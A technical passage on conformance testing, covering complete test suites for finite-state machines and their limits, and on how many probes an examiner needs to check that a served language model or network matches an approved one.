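Adding a chain of $k$ states to the counter can hide such a lock. After $aab$, the machine enters the first added state instead of state 0. Each added state imitates the state the counter should be in at that point. In each added state, the right input leads to the next state in the chain, and the other input returns the machine to normal counting. The right input produces a wrong output only in the last added state. The key is the sequence of $k$ inputs that leads through the chain to that wrong output.

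There are two choices for each of the $k$ inputs, so there are $2^k$ possible keys, each belonging to a different faulty machine. A machine gives a wrong output only when the last $k$ inputs match its key. Each input completes at most one sequence of $k$ inputs, so it can expose at most one of these machines. Catching all of them therefore takes at least $2^k$ inputs, or more than a million for 20 extra states. Adapting later tests to earlier results does not help, because every output is correct until the key is complete.

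With $p$ possible inputs, the minimum is $p^k$. Other methods can produce a shorter suite than the W-method, but any suite that covers every machine with up to $m$ states still grows exponentially in $k$.

### Shorter suites with the same guarantee

Several later methods keep the limit of $m$ states and save on how they recognise the state that a transition reaches.

| Method | How it recognises states | What it saves |
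|---|---|---|
| W | Applies all of $W$ every time | The baseline |
| Wp | Applies all of $W$ to the states that $V$ reaches, then only the sequences each state needs | Sequences in the second phase |
| HSI | Gives each state its own fixed set of sequences from the start | The full use of $W$ in the first phase |
| H | Chooses sequences for each pair of states while building the suite | Sequences that existing tests can replace |
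| SPY | Attaches checks to any route already shown to reach the same state | Separate tests, and so resets |

The brake controller has four inputs: the driver and the computer can each send an "on" or "off" command. With no extra states, the W-method gives 20 tests and 56 inputs after removing prefixes. The Wp-method, which Fujiwara and colleagues introduced, reduces this to 14 tests and 38 inputs by using fewer commands to check where some transitions lead. If a transition should lead to "braking for the driver", the computer's "off" command is enough to check it, because this is the only state in which the brakes stay on after that command. Similarly, the driver's "off" command is enough to check a transition to "braking for the computer". Only transitions to "released" need both commands.

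The HSI-method drops the first phase, which uses all of $W$, but the states' individual sets must then be "harmonized": the sets of any two states must share a sequence that separates those states. The two braking states can no longer each use a single, different command, so one of them has to use both, which brings the suite to 16 tests. The H-method chooses sequences for each pair of states instead of using fixed sets, which brings the suite back to 14 tests.

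Soucha and Bogdanov use a turnstile to show how the SPY-method shortens a test suite. A coin ($c$) unlocks the turnstile, and a push ($p$) when it is unlocked lets one person through and locks it again. With one extra state allowed, the W-method and the H-method both need six tests and 22 inputs. One of the six tests is $cpcp$. The SPY-method shows that another route leads to the same state as $cp$, then adds the remaining $cp$ to an existing test that follows that route, which reduces the suite to five tests and 20 inputs.

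Soucha and Bogdanov combined the H- and SPY-methods into SPYH and compared six methods on 3,400 random machines with 10 to 1,000 states and five possible inputs. SPYH produced suites with the fewest tests and the fewest total inputs, and took less than two seconds to build a suite for a machine with 1,000 states and no extra states. But for all six methods, each extra state multiplied the size of the suite by five, the number of possible inputs. An examiner can therefore use these methods to reduce the testing needed for a given limit on extra states, but they do little to make a much higher limit practical.

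A smaller characterizing set also shortens the suite, since the W-method repeats every sequence in $W$ after every route. Finding some characterizing set is easy, and a minimal machine with $n$ states always has one with at most $n-1$ sequences. Finding the smallest is PSPACE-hard, because Türker, Hierons and Jourdan (2021), in *Minimizing Characterizing sets*, proved that deciding whether a machine has a characterizing set with at most $K$ sequences is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for all cases. If $K$ limits the total length of the sequences instead of their number, the problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are widely believed to be easier, but nobody knows a fast general algorithm for them either. Türker and colleagues reduced the number of W-method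 tests by 37.3% on average with a search that finds small sets but doesn't guarantee the smallest.

### Limiting where extra states can be

In 1964, Frederick Hennie called for test methods that would remain practical when a faulty machine had many extra states. Vaandrager and Melse answer by changing the fault domain. They replace the limit on the number of states with the assumption that the examiner can reach every state of the implementation by applying a sequence from a set $A$ followed by at most $k$ arbitrary inputs. The set $A$ is usually a state cover of the specification, such as $V$. They call a suite k-A-complete if it catches every faulty machine that meets this assumption and every machine, of any size, in which two different sequences from $A$ lead to equivalent states.

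They prove that the Wp- and HSI-methods already produce such suites. The W-method does too, as a special case of Wp. The eight tests for a counter with one extra state therefore cover machines with four states and also those with up to seven in which every state is at most one input away from a state that $V$ reaches. With $k = 10$, the old assumption allows 13 states and the new one allows up to 4,095, for the same 4,096 tests. For the FreeBSD model with $k = 2$, the new assumption allows up to 9,309 states instead of 57.

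This is consistent with the combination-lock argument. The number of tests still grows exponentially with $k$, but $k$ now measures how far an extra state can be from familiar ones. A lock whose chain is longer than $k$ inputs violates the assumption, so the suite may miss it.

The H-, SPY- and SPYH-methods do not always give the stronger guarantee. For the turnstile, Vaandrager and Melse found a faulty five-state machine that passes all five of SPYH's tests. Each of its states is within one input of a state that $\varepsilon$ or $c$ reaches. The machine gives a wrong output on $cpcp$, a test that the W-method includes and SPYH omits. This does not violate SPYH's guarantee, which covers only machines with up to three states. An examiner who doubts the limit on states has a reason to prefer the W-method's longer suite.

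To check whether extra states really do lie close to familiar ones, Vaandrager and Melse examined 261 models of software for four security protocols, including TLS, which protects web traffic, and SSH, which engineers use to log in to remote computers. For each protocol, $A$ contained the steps of a normal session and a sequence that typically leads to a dead end. In 252 of the models, every state was within three inputs of a state that $A$ reached. In the other nine, some states were up to six inputs away, but all nine models came from software with bugs that a suite for $k = 3$ can catch. However, other researchers had obtained the models by black-box testing, so the models may lack states that the testing missed.

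The same researchers cite experiments by Felix Hübner and colleagues, who planted bugs in a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites from the W- and Wp-methods caught considerably more of these bugs than random testing, even when a bug gave the system more states than the methods assumed. This supports using the suites when an examiner cannot justify the assumed limit on states, although a pass is then only evidence of conformance rather than proof.

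An examiner may also run out of time or lose access before finishing a suite. In *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness*, Vaandrager keeps all results in one tree and marks two points in it as "apart" when the same inputs have produced different outputs from them. Vaandrager's later paper with Melse proposes measuring progress by counting these proven differences and the parts of the tree already explored. The examiner can then start with the tests that would add most to the count.

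Researchers who reconstruct a machine's diagram from its responses already use both guarantees. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) describes how they treat each reconstruction as a specification and test the real system against it. The choice of $k$ depends on the kind of system. In industrial control software, an early choice can restrict behaviour much later, so $k = 3$, which works for security protocols, may be too small.

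## How far the finite-state guarantee carries over to neural networks

The W-method's guarantee depends on four assumptions about the implementation: it has at most a known number of states, it always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, it has a working reset, and it does not change during the test. A language model in public service does not fully meet any of them. The limit on states is the most serious problem, because without one no finite set of tests can provide the guarantee.

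### The number of states

At temperature 0, a language model can in principle be a finite-state machine. Its next token depends only on the text in its context window, the most text it can process at once, so each possible text can count as a state. If the vocabulary has $v$ tokens and the window holds $L$ of them, there are $v^L$ ways to fill it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 give $10^{5000}$ possible texts, and many services accept far longer ones.

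Some histories may be equivalent, which would make the true number of states smaller. But an examiner would have to prove which ones are, and cannot do that by sending probes. The method also starts from a diagram of the specification, which nobody can draw for a model of this size. Even with no extra states, the examiner would have to try all 100,000 possible next tokens from every known state.

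*Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse, 2024) notes that Chow, one of the W-method's inventors, thought the limit on states reasonable for testers who had carefully analysed the specification and constructed the design. This reasoning relies on knowledge from the development process. A provider could make that argument for a filter with a documented counter, but a language model's states come from training, and no engineer has designed or listed them.

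Even a long test suite guarantees conformance only if the number of states in the tested machine is limited. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) shows that if the specification has $n$ states, and the shortest test that is not the beginning of another test has $\ell$ inputs, the suite misses some faulty machine with at most $(\ell+1)n$ states. For the four tests of the three-state counter, the shortest such test is $baa$, so the guarantee must fail by 12 states, and it already fails at four.

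An examiner could shrink the problem by treating 20 fixed prompts as the only inputs. That would still leave about 10 trillion possible ten-prompt conversations, and passing the test would not show whether the deployed model matches the approved one on any other prompt.

### Randomness, resets and changes during the test

Above temperature 0, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but the same text produces the same next-token distribution apart from small rounding differences. An examiner who could read the whole distribution could therefore treat the model as a nearly deterministic machine that outputs lists of probabilities. However, services that report log-probabilities usually give them for only a few tokens. Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but rounding can still change the answer when the two most likely tokens are almost tied.

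Starting a new conversation does not reliably reset a service that remembers a customer's preferences or restricts an account after suspicious requests, because the next conversation then starts in a different state. Gargantini describes methods that need no reset, but they require every state to be reachable from every other. A conversation normally doesn't meet this requirement, because its text only grows and no message can return the model to an empty conversation.

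Resets can also make faults harder to find. Gargantini reports that empirical studies favour methods without them, because long input sequences are more likely to reach extra states where faults lie. An examiner who opens a new conversation for every short probe cannot find a fault that appears only after fifty messages, so some probes should be long conversations.

The last assumption matters because the W-method combines answers from separate tests to draw conclusions about one machine. Suppose a provider runs the counting filter on two servers. One is correct, and the other has the transfer error described earlier, which only the test $aabaa$ exposes. If each new conversation goes to a random server, the suite passes half the time, even though half the users get the faulty filter. The chance that ten runs of the suite all pass is 1 in 1,024. But if only 1% of conversations reach a faulty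 server, ten runs all pass about 90% of the time.

### Specifications that allow several answers

Many communications protocols leave some choices to the manufacturer, so researchers have extended the theory to nondeterministic specifications, which permit more than one output for the same input. Petrenko, Yevtushenko and Bochmann (1996), in *Testing deterministic implementations from nondeterministic FSM specifications*, replace equivalence with a looser relation called reduction. Let $\text{out}_A(\alpha)$ be the set of output sequences that machine $A$ can produce for the input sequence $\alpha$. An implementation $B$ is a reduction of the specification $A$ if

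$$\text{out}_B(\alpha) \subseteq \text{out}_A(\alpha) \quad \text{for every } \alpha$$

For example, a specification might allow a filter to respond to a third disallowed request with either a warning or a refusal. A filter that always warns or always refuses conforms, but one that neither warns nor refuses fails.

A finite suite can still be complete for this relation if the implementation is deterministic and has at most $m$ states. When the two machines run on the same inputs, each step gives a pair of states, one from each machine, and there are at most $mn$ such pairs. The shortest route to a forbidden output never visits the same pair twice, so it has at most $mn$ inputs. Testing every input sequence of length $mn$ therefore catches every faulty implementation. With two inputs and three states in each machine, this takes $2^9 = 512$ tests.

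The state-counting method of Petrenko and colleagues shortens this list by ending a test once some pair of states must have come up twice. The suites can still be large, even for small machines. In an example from *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021), an adaptive version produced 39 tests for a two-state specification and a three-state implementation. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) reduces the number of tests for a stricter relation (strong reduction) by checking whether the suite already contains a sequence that separates two states before adding another.

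If the implementation is nondeterministic too, running a test once may not reveal every output it can produce. Testers usually assume that enough repetitions will. This is reasonable for a protocol with two or three permitted replies. But a tester would have to run a test 2,995 times for a 95% chance of seeing an answer whose probability is 1 in 1,000, and a language model has far more possible answers than anyone could collect.

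Reduction also fails at a more basic level for language models, because the softmax formula given earlier assigns every token a positive probability at any temperature above 0. Unless the serving software removes some tokens, the approved model can in principle produce any text, so every other model with the same vocabulary is a reduction of it. Petrenko and colleagues prove that, when the implementation can use only the specification's outputs, a tester may drop any part of a test for which the specification permits every possible output, which in this case would be the entire test suite.

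Some serving software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the top 50. A token outside the approved model's top 50 would then violate reduction. But reduction still ignores how often each answer occurs. A substitute that answers "yes" 65% of the time instead of 50% would pass, because both models can give either answer.

### Weighted automata

Weighted automata are finite-state models that can include probabilities. Each transition has a numerical weight. To find a string's value, one multiplies the weights along each path that reads it, together with a starting and a stopping weight, and adds the products. If the values are never negative and sum to 1 over all strings, the automaton defines a probability distribution.

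Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose approximating a language model with such an automaton and then testing a black box against it. Their method relies on the Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every possible beginning $p$ of a string and a column for every possible ending $s$. If $f(w)$ is the value of string $w$, each entry is

$$H[p,s] = f(ps)$$

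Consider a system that writes the letter $a$ repeatedly and stops with probability 1/2 before each letter. The empty string has probability 1/2, $a$ has 1/4, $aa$ has 1/8 and so on. With beginnings and endings in order of length, the matrix starts

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/4 & 1/8 & \cdots \\ 1/4 & 1/8 & 1/16 & \cdots \\ 1/8 & 1/16 & 1/32 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}$$

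Each row is half the one above it, so the matrix has rank 1. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed in 1961 that a weighted automaton can compute a function on strings exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank. The rank is the number of states the automaton needs, which here is one.

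Other distributions have no finite automaton. Suppose a system writes some number of $a$s followed by the same number of $b$s. After $aaab$, only the ending $bb$ is possible, and after $aaaab$ only $bbb$. Each additional $a$ at the start gives a row whose only non-zero entry is in a new column, so the rank is infinite. A finite automaton can only approximate this system, for example by ignoring strings above a certain length.

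Agarwal and colleagues start with attention, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. For each new token, it computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens so far. They show that a recurrent neural network, which reads tokens in order and updates a memory of fixed size, can compute this average by keeping running totals. The weights depend on the newest token, so the network must restart the calculation each time a token arrives.

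The second step, spectral learning, builds the automaton from the function's values. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a maximum length $\theta$ for the beginnings and endings, and fill in that part of the Hankel matrix.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into simple components in order of size, and keep the largest $r$.
3. Use these components to calculate the starting and stopping weights and one table of transition weights for each token.

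If the matrix has rank exactly $r$, the automaton reproduces the function on all strings up to length $\theta$. Otherwise, its error depends on the components left out, and longer strings add further error.

The proof covers a decoder with a single attention layer, but commercial language models have many layers, with other calculations between them. The matrix also grows exponentially with the maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, it has about $10^{10}$ rows and as many columns, or $10^{20}$ entries. The researchers describe this growth as the main obstacle, and they have not run the method on real transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

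### Testing a distribution over strings

An examiner with a suitable automaton could use it as the reference and collect answers from the served system. Let $Q$ be the automaton's distribution and $P$ the unknown distribution of the answers. Agarwal and colleagues measure their difference by

$$\|P-Q\|_1 = \sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

which is twice the total variation distance used earlier. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, their identity test chooses a length $\theta$ such that $Q$ gives longer strings a total probability below $\varepsilon/3$. It rejects the system if more than $\varepsilon/3$ of its answers are longer than that. Otherwise it runs an existing test for finite sets on the remaining answers.

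If $k$ is the number of strings up to length $\theta$ and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{k}{\log k}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of at most two tokens, $k/\log k$ alone is about 400 million. For answers of up to ten tokens, $k$ is about $10^{50}$.

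The proof does not support the sharp boundary stated in the theorem, which is acceptance whenever the distance is below $\varepsilon$ and rejection whenever it is above. The finite test in the proof only separates distances of $\varepsilon/3$ from distances of $\varepsilon$. No test with a limited number of samples could reliably distinguish a distance just below $\varepsilon$ from one just above it. An examiner can therefore expect reliable verdicts only when the distance is well below or well above the tolerance.

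Even a reliable test of this kind checks the overall distribution and can miss a fault on rare inputs. A verifier is "sound" if it never certifies a system that breaks the rule. Agarwal and colleagues point out that to certify correct behavior on every input in a set $D$, any sound black-box verifier needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of $D$. They give no proof, but the combination-lock argument applies here too, since a system may fail on a single input that the examiner has not tried. If $D$ contains every text up to $n$ tokens long, its size is roughly $v^n$. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification requires input sets with enough structure to reason about many inputs together.

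### Comparing two sets of weights

Reasoning about many inputs together is easier for an examiner who has both weight files. If the files are identical, comparing hashes is enough. But the approval may allow quantization, which changes the file, and the examiner may then want proof that the outputs stay within a tolerance.

Most research on this problem concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, translate two such networks into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Both networks share the same input variables. Each unit becomes an equation for its weighted sum $z$ and a condition for its output $h$:

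$$(z \ge 0 \land h = z) \lor (z < 0 \land h = 0)$$

The last condition requires the networks' outputs $y$ and $y'$ to differ by at least $\varepsilon$. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the conditions, they include an input on which the outputs differ by that much. If it proves that no such values exist, the outputs differ by less than $\varepsilon$ on every input in the region.

Suppose rounding turns the network $\max(0, 2.1x)$ into $\max(0, 2x)$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The outputs differ most at $x = 1$, by 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the solver finds a counterexample, such as $x = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it proves that none exists.

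Larger networks are much harder because each unit can be on or off. For any fixed combination, both networks are linear and easy to compare, but 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ combinations. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding an input on which two ReLU networks differ by at least $\varepsilon$ is NP-complete, so proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. The proof converts any question about whether one network can satisfy given linear conditions, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into a comparison of two networks. Running both networks on a counterexample is enough to check it, but no known fast method can rule out counterexamples for every pair of networks.

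*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem remains coNP-complete even when the two networks only have to give the same top-ranked answer.

Many checkers use approximations to avoid going through every combination. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) tracks the difference between corresponding units, layer by layer. In the example above, a checker that analysed the networks separately would establish only that one output lies between 0 and 2.1 and the other between 0 and 2, so its limit on the difference would be 2.1. Tracking the difference directly gives a limit of 0.1. If the limit at the output is too loose, ReluDiff divides the input region into smaller parts and repeats the analysis on each.

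This works best when the two networks have the same structure and similar weights. The 2021 method from Teuber and colleagues instead sends whole regions of inputs through one network and then the other, so it can also compare networks with different structures.

| Study | Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eleftheriadis and colleagues | One or two of 7,960 parameters in a digit-recognition network | One change: proof within a loose tolerance in 30 seconds. Two changes: no answer in 10 minutes |
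| Paulsen and colleagues | Weights cut from 32 to 16 bits, in networks with up to 4,096 hidden units | 745 of 842 cases proved; no rival tool proved more than 413 |
| Teuber and colleagues, 2021 | Retraining of two aircraft collision-avoidance networks | Proofs for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in about 3 and 5 minutes |
| Teuber and colleagues, 2024 | Pruning (removal of weights or units) in digit-recognition networks | 352 cases proved; the next-best tool proved 175 |

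Each proof covers only a chosen region of inputs. For the largest network in the ReluDiff study, a typical region contained every image whose pixels each differed from those of a given image by at most three shades of grey. ReluDiff completed the proof in 22 of 100 such cases, and in all 100 when only three pixels could vary.

Proving that a compressed network matches the original on all inputs is usually impossible, because compression almost always changes some answers. The 2024 study by Teuber and colleagues therefore proposes a check that requires the two networks to give the same top answer only where the original's confidence is at least a chosen level, such as 90%. This could suit a small safety classifier, where an examiner may accept disagreement about borderline requests. In tests on networks for a particle detector, their tool proved 77 cases, while a leading general-purpose tool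 proved 18. However, the guarantee covers very few inputs if the required confidence is extremely close to 100%.

Another approach accepts a small share of exceptions. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that the two networks' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on at least a share $\gamma$ of an input region. Its method takes into account that the differences caused by compression usually vary little, which raised the proven share from 13.9% to 23.6% in one small example. It also handles pruned networks, by replacing each removed unit with one that always outputs zero. But the networks may agree on a smaller share of users' requests than of the region, because the requests may be concentrated where the networks disagree.

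Checkers can also save work by reusing proofs about the original network. *MUC-G4* (2025) does this and finds that more of the proofs remain valid after quantization than after pruning.

Language models are much harder to check than any of the networks in these studies. The largest network in the ReluDiff study has about four million weights, while language models often have billions. Attention also uses exponentials, which most SMT solvers cannot handle, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues note. An examiner with both weight files can still run the two models on the same prompts and compare their full next-token distributions. This gives the distance for each prompt without repeated sampling, but it does not prove anything about untested prompts.

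## Working out how many probes are needed

No finite set of probes can prove that two language models match on every input, so an examiner must make a narrower claim. The number of probes needed depends mostly on what the examiner is willing to assume about how the served system might differ from the approved one. Three hundred probes are enough under some assumptions, but others would require more than any examiner could send.

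### Random prompts

Suppose the examiner wants to limit how often users get a different answer. Let $\delta$ be the share of prompts on which the two systems visibly differ. The examiner draws $n$ prompts independently and at random from the kind of prompts that users send. Each one misses the difference with probability $1-\delta$, so the probability that they all miss is

$$(1-\delta)^n$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be 0.05 or less, which requires

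$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)} \approx \frac{3}{\delta}$$

That is 299 probes for a difference on 1% of prompts, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one prompt in a million.

If all 299 answers match, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the systems differ on less than 1% of prompts. A service that differed on 1% or more would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. The probability that this service differs on less than 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the provider was to change the model.

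The calculation assumes that a difference shows up whenever the examiner uses an affected prompt. If it shows up only half the time, because the answers are random, the chance that a probe reveals it falls from 1% to 0.5% and the examiner needs 598 probes.

It also assumes that an honest provider never produces a mismatch, but rounding can change an answer even at temperature 0. If this happens on 0.1% of prompts, a test that allows no mismatches in 299 probes flags an honest provider 26% of the time. Allowing a few mismatches and sending more probes reduces these false alarms. With 628 probes and up to two mismatches allowed, the test still catches a 1% difference 95% of the time, and the false-alarm rate falls to 2.6%.

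The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the examiner drew the prompts. If dangerous requests make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 299 prompts contains about three of them, which provide very little evidence of how the service handles such requests. An examiner who cares about dangerous requests should draw all 299 prompts from that category. Random sampling is also very unlikely to detect a change triggered by one secret phrase, since the phrase may never come up in ordinary traffic. The result is meaningless if the provider can recognise the examiner's prompts and treat them differently.

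### Partial substitution

A provider might serve the approved model most of the time and send some requests to a cheaper one. If the substitution rate is 1% and the provider picks requests at random, the chance that 200 requests include at least one substitute answer is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

For a 95% chance, the examiner again needs 299 requests. But receiving a substitute answer is different from recognising it.

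*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which infrastructure faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. At that rate, any 18 requests have a 95% chance of including an affected one, yet the problem went undetected for weeks.

Suppose the examiner has a classifier that flags 80% of the substitute's answers but also 1% of the approved model's. Over 200 requests to an honest provider, it flags two answers on average. If the provider uses the substitute for 1% of requests, the average rises to 3.6. An honest provider would produce four or more flags about 14% of the time, so 200 requests are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the examiner needs about 1,200 requests.

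Without a classifier this good, the cost rises much faster. If $P_B$ is the substitute's distribution and $s$ is the substitution rate, users receive answers from the mixture

$$P_S = (1-s)P_A + sP_B$$

If a deployment sends a fraction $s$ of its queries to a substitute model, the total variation distance between its outputs and the approved model's is $s$ times the distance between the two models. At a substitution rate of 1%, this distance cannot exceed 0.01, however different the substitute is. If the approved model answers a question with "yes" 50% of the time and the substitute does so 65% of the time, about 85 repetitions are enough to detect a full substitution with the usual error rates. With a 1% substitution rate, the share of "yes" answers rises only to 50.15%, and detecting that takes about 870,000 repetitions. Making the substitution 100 times rarer makes the test about 10,000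 times longer because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

A probe that the approved model would never answer in the substitute's way avoids this penalty, because a single such answer proves that the approved model did not produce it. The number of probes needed then grows only in proportion to $1/s$, as in the calculation for 299 requests.

All these figures assume that the provider chooses a model separately for each request. If it instead assigns 1% of accounts to the cheaper model, 200 requests from a single account have only a 1% chance of including a substitute answer, so the examiner would need 299 accounts.

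### A list of known suspects

An examiner may be able to name the likely substitutes, such as earlier versions of the model, smaller models from the same company, and compressed copies. If the examiner can run every suspect and all outputs are deterministic, the examiner needs only one separating probe per suspect, which is a prompt that the suspect and the approved model answer differently. A thousand suspects need at most 1,000 probes, and usually far fewer, because one prompt can rule out many suspects. If each prompt had an even chance of ruling out any given suspect, 15 prompts would leave only about a 3% chance that any of the thousand remained.

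With random outputs, a single answer rarely rules anything out, so the examiner has to add up weak evidence. Chernoff information measures how much evidence one probe gives. For the approved model's distribution $P_A$ and a suspect's distribution $P_B$, it is

$$C = -\min_{0\le\lambda\le1}\, \ln \sum_y P_A(y)^{\lambda}\,P_B(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

This is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. A question that one model answers "yes" 50% of the time and the other 80% gives about 0.053.

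After $n$ independent probes, the examiner calculates how probable the collected answers are under each model. The served system passes if the approved model makes them more probable than any suspect does. For any one suspect, the probability that the answers favour the wrong model is at most $e^{-nC}$. An honest provider fails only if at least one of the $M$ suspects comes out ahead, and the probability of that is at most $M$ times as large. To keep the false-alarm rate below $\beta$, it is therefore enough to send

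$$n \ge \frac{\ln(M/\beta)}{C}$$

With 1,000 suspects, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.05 of Chernoff information per probe, this gives $\ln(20{,}000)/0.05$, or about 200 probes. The probability that a substitute from the list goes undetected is then at most about 1 in 20,000. A list of a million suspects would need only about 340 probes, because the number grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

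The quality of the probes matters much more than the length of the list. If each probe separated the models only as well as the question with 50% and 65% "yes" answers, the information per probe would be about 0.012, and the examiner would need about 850 probes for the same 1,000 suspects. The calculation also assumes that every probe provides at least 0.05 of information against every suspect. If only one probe in ten provides any information about a particular suspect, ruling out that suspect takes about ten times as many probes.

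A suspect list, like the fault domain in finite-state testing, defines the wrong systems that a test must catch. But a fault domain follows from a rule, such as a limit on the number of states, so it includes machines that nobody has thought of. For the three-state counter with two inputs and two outputs, there are $6^6 = 46{,}656$ ways to fill in a three-state table, and the W-method's four tests catch every faulty one. A list of language models follows no such rule. If the provider serves a newly fine-tuned model that isn't on the list, the approved model may still fit the answers better than any suspect does, in which case the service passes. Adding a suspect requires few extra probes, but the examiner needs access to that suspect to learn its distribution, which is rarely possible for a company's unreleased models.

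### Any alternative at all

An examiner who cannot list the suspected substitute models can test whether the served distribution differs from the approved one in any way. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how many samples this takes when there are $k$ possible outcomes. Most of their results use the distance $\|P-Q\|_1$, which is twice the total variation distance. In this part and the next, $\varepsilon$ is this doubled distance, so a total variation distance of 0.05 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

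In identity testing, the examiner knows the reference distribution exactly and draws samples from the unknown one. The test has to accept if the two are equal and reject if they are at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The number of samples it needs is of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, established this for a uniform reference, in which all outcomes are equally likely. The test counts coincidences, or pairs of samples with the same outcome, as in the birthday problem. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs among $N$ samples, and under the uniform distribution each pair matches with probability $1/k$. If the true distribution is $\varepsilon$ away from uniform, the expected number of matches is higher by a factor of at least $1+\varepsilon^2$. This increase, about $N^2\varepsilon^2/2k$, is large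 compared with the random variation of about $N/\sqrt{2k}$ once $N$ is well above $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$.

The test therefore works long before the examiner has seen most of the outcomes. Learning the whole distribution to the same accuracy would take about $k/\varepsilon^2$ samples, according to *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013).

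Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For a single token in reply to a single prompt, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula for identity testing gives about 36,000 samples, compared with 12.8 million for learning the distribution. These formulas leave out constant factors. If the reference is uniform and the difference is spread evenly, counting coincidences takes about 126,000 samples for a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. Paninski also proves that no test is reliable when $N^2\varepsilon^4 < k\ln 5$, so any reliable test here needs at least about 45,000 samples.

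Greater certainty is fairly cheap. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) shows that the number of samples needed for an error probability $\beta$ is of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k\ln(1/\beta)}+\ln(1/\beta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With a vocabulary of this size, reducing the error probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 requires only about 40% more probes.

Usually the examiner does not know the approved model's distribution exactly and has only a reference sample. Both distributions are then unknown, and the problem is called closeness testing. Chan and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed from each system is of the order of

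$$\max\left\{\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

For the Llama 3 vocabulary and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 55,000 samples from each. An examiner with a private copy of the approved model can make fewer requests to the public service by collecting a very large reference sample from the copy. In the limit, the reference distribution is effectively known, and the examiner needs only as many requests as identity testing requires.

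Real next-token distributions are seldom close to uniform, which helps a great deal. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, worked out the cost for each particular reference distribution $p$. Leaving constants aside, it is never more than

$$\frac{\|p\|_{2/3}}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{where } \|p\|_{2/3} = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

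For a uniform distribution over $k$ outcomes, $\|p\|_{2/3}$ equals $\sqrt{k}$, so this agrees with the general formula. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is about 1.6, and the formula gives about 160 samples instead of 36,000. Very unlikely tokens barely affect the number of samples as long as their combined probability is well below $\varepsilon$. An examiner can therefore avoid most of the sampling by choosing prompts with only a few plausible next tokens, although the test result then applies only to those prompts.

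### The price of tolerance

Identity and closeness tests promise to accept only a served system that is exactly equal to the approved one. An approval record that allows small differences calls for tolerant testing, in which the test accepts distances up to $\varepsilon_1$ and rejects distances of $\varepsilon_2$ or more. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, determined the cost up to a logarithmic factor. It depends on the ratio $r = \varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2^2$ and is of the order of

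$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{k\,\max(r,\,r^2)}{\log k}$$

With no tolerance, the second term disappears. When $\varepsilon_1$ is half of $\varepsilon_2$, the number of probes needed grows almost in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. Canonne and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Gregory and Paul Valiant. The test for weighted automata by Agarwal and colleagues has a $k/\log k$ term because it relies on a tolerant test of this kind.

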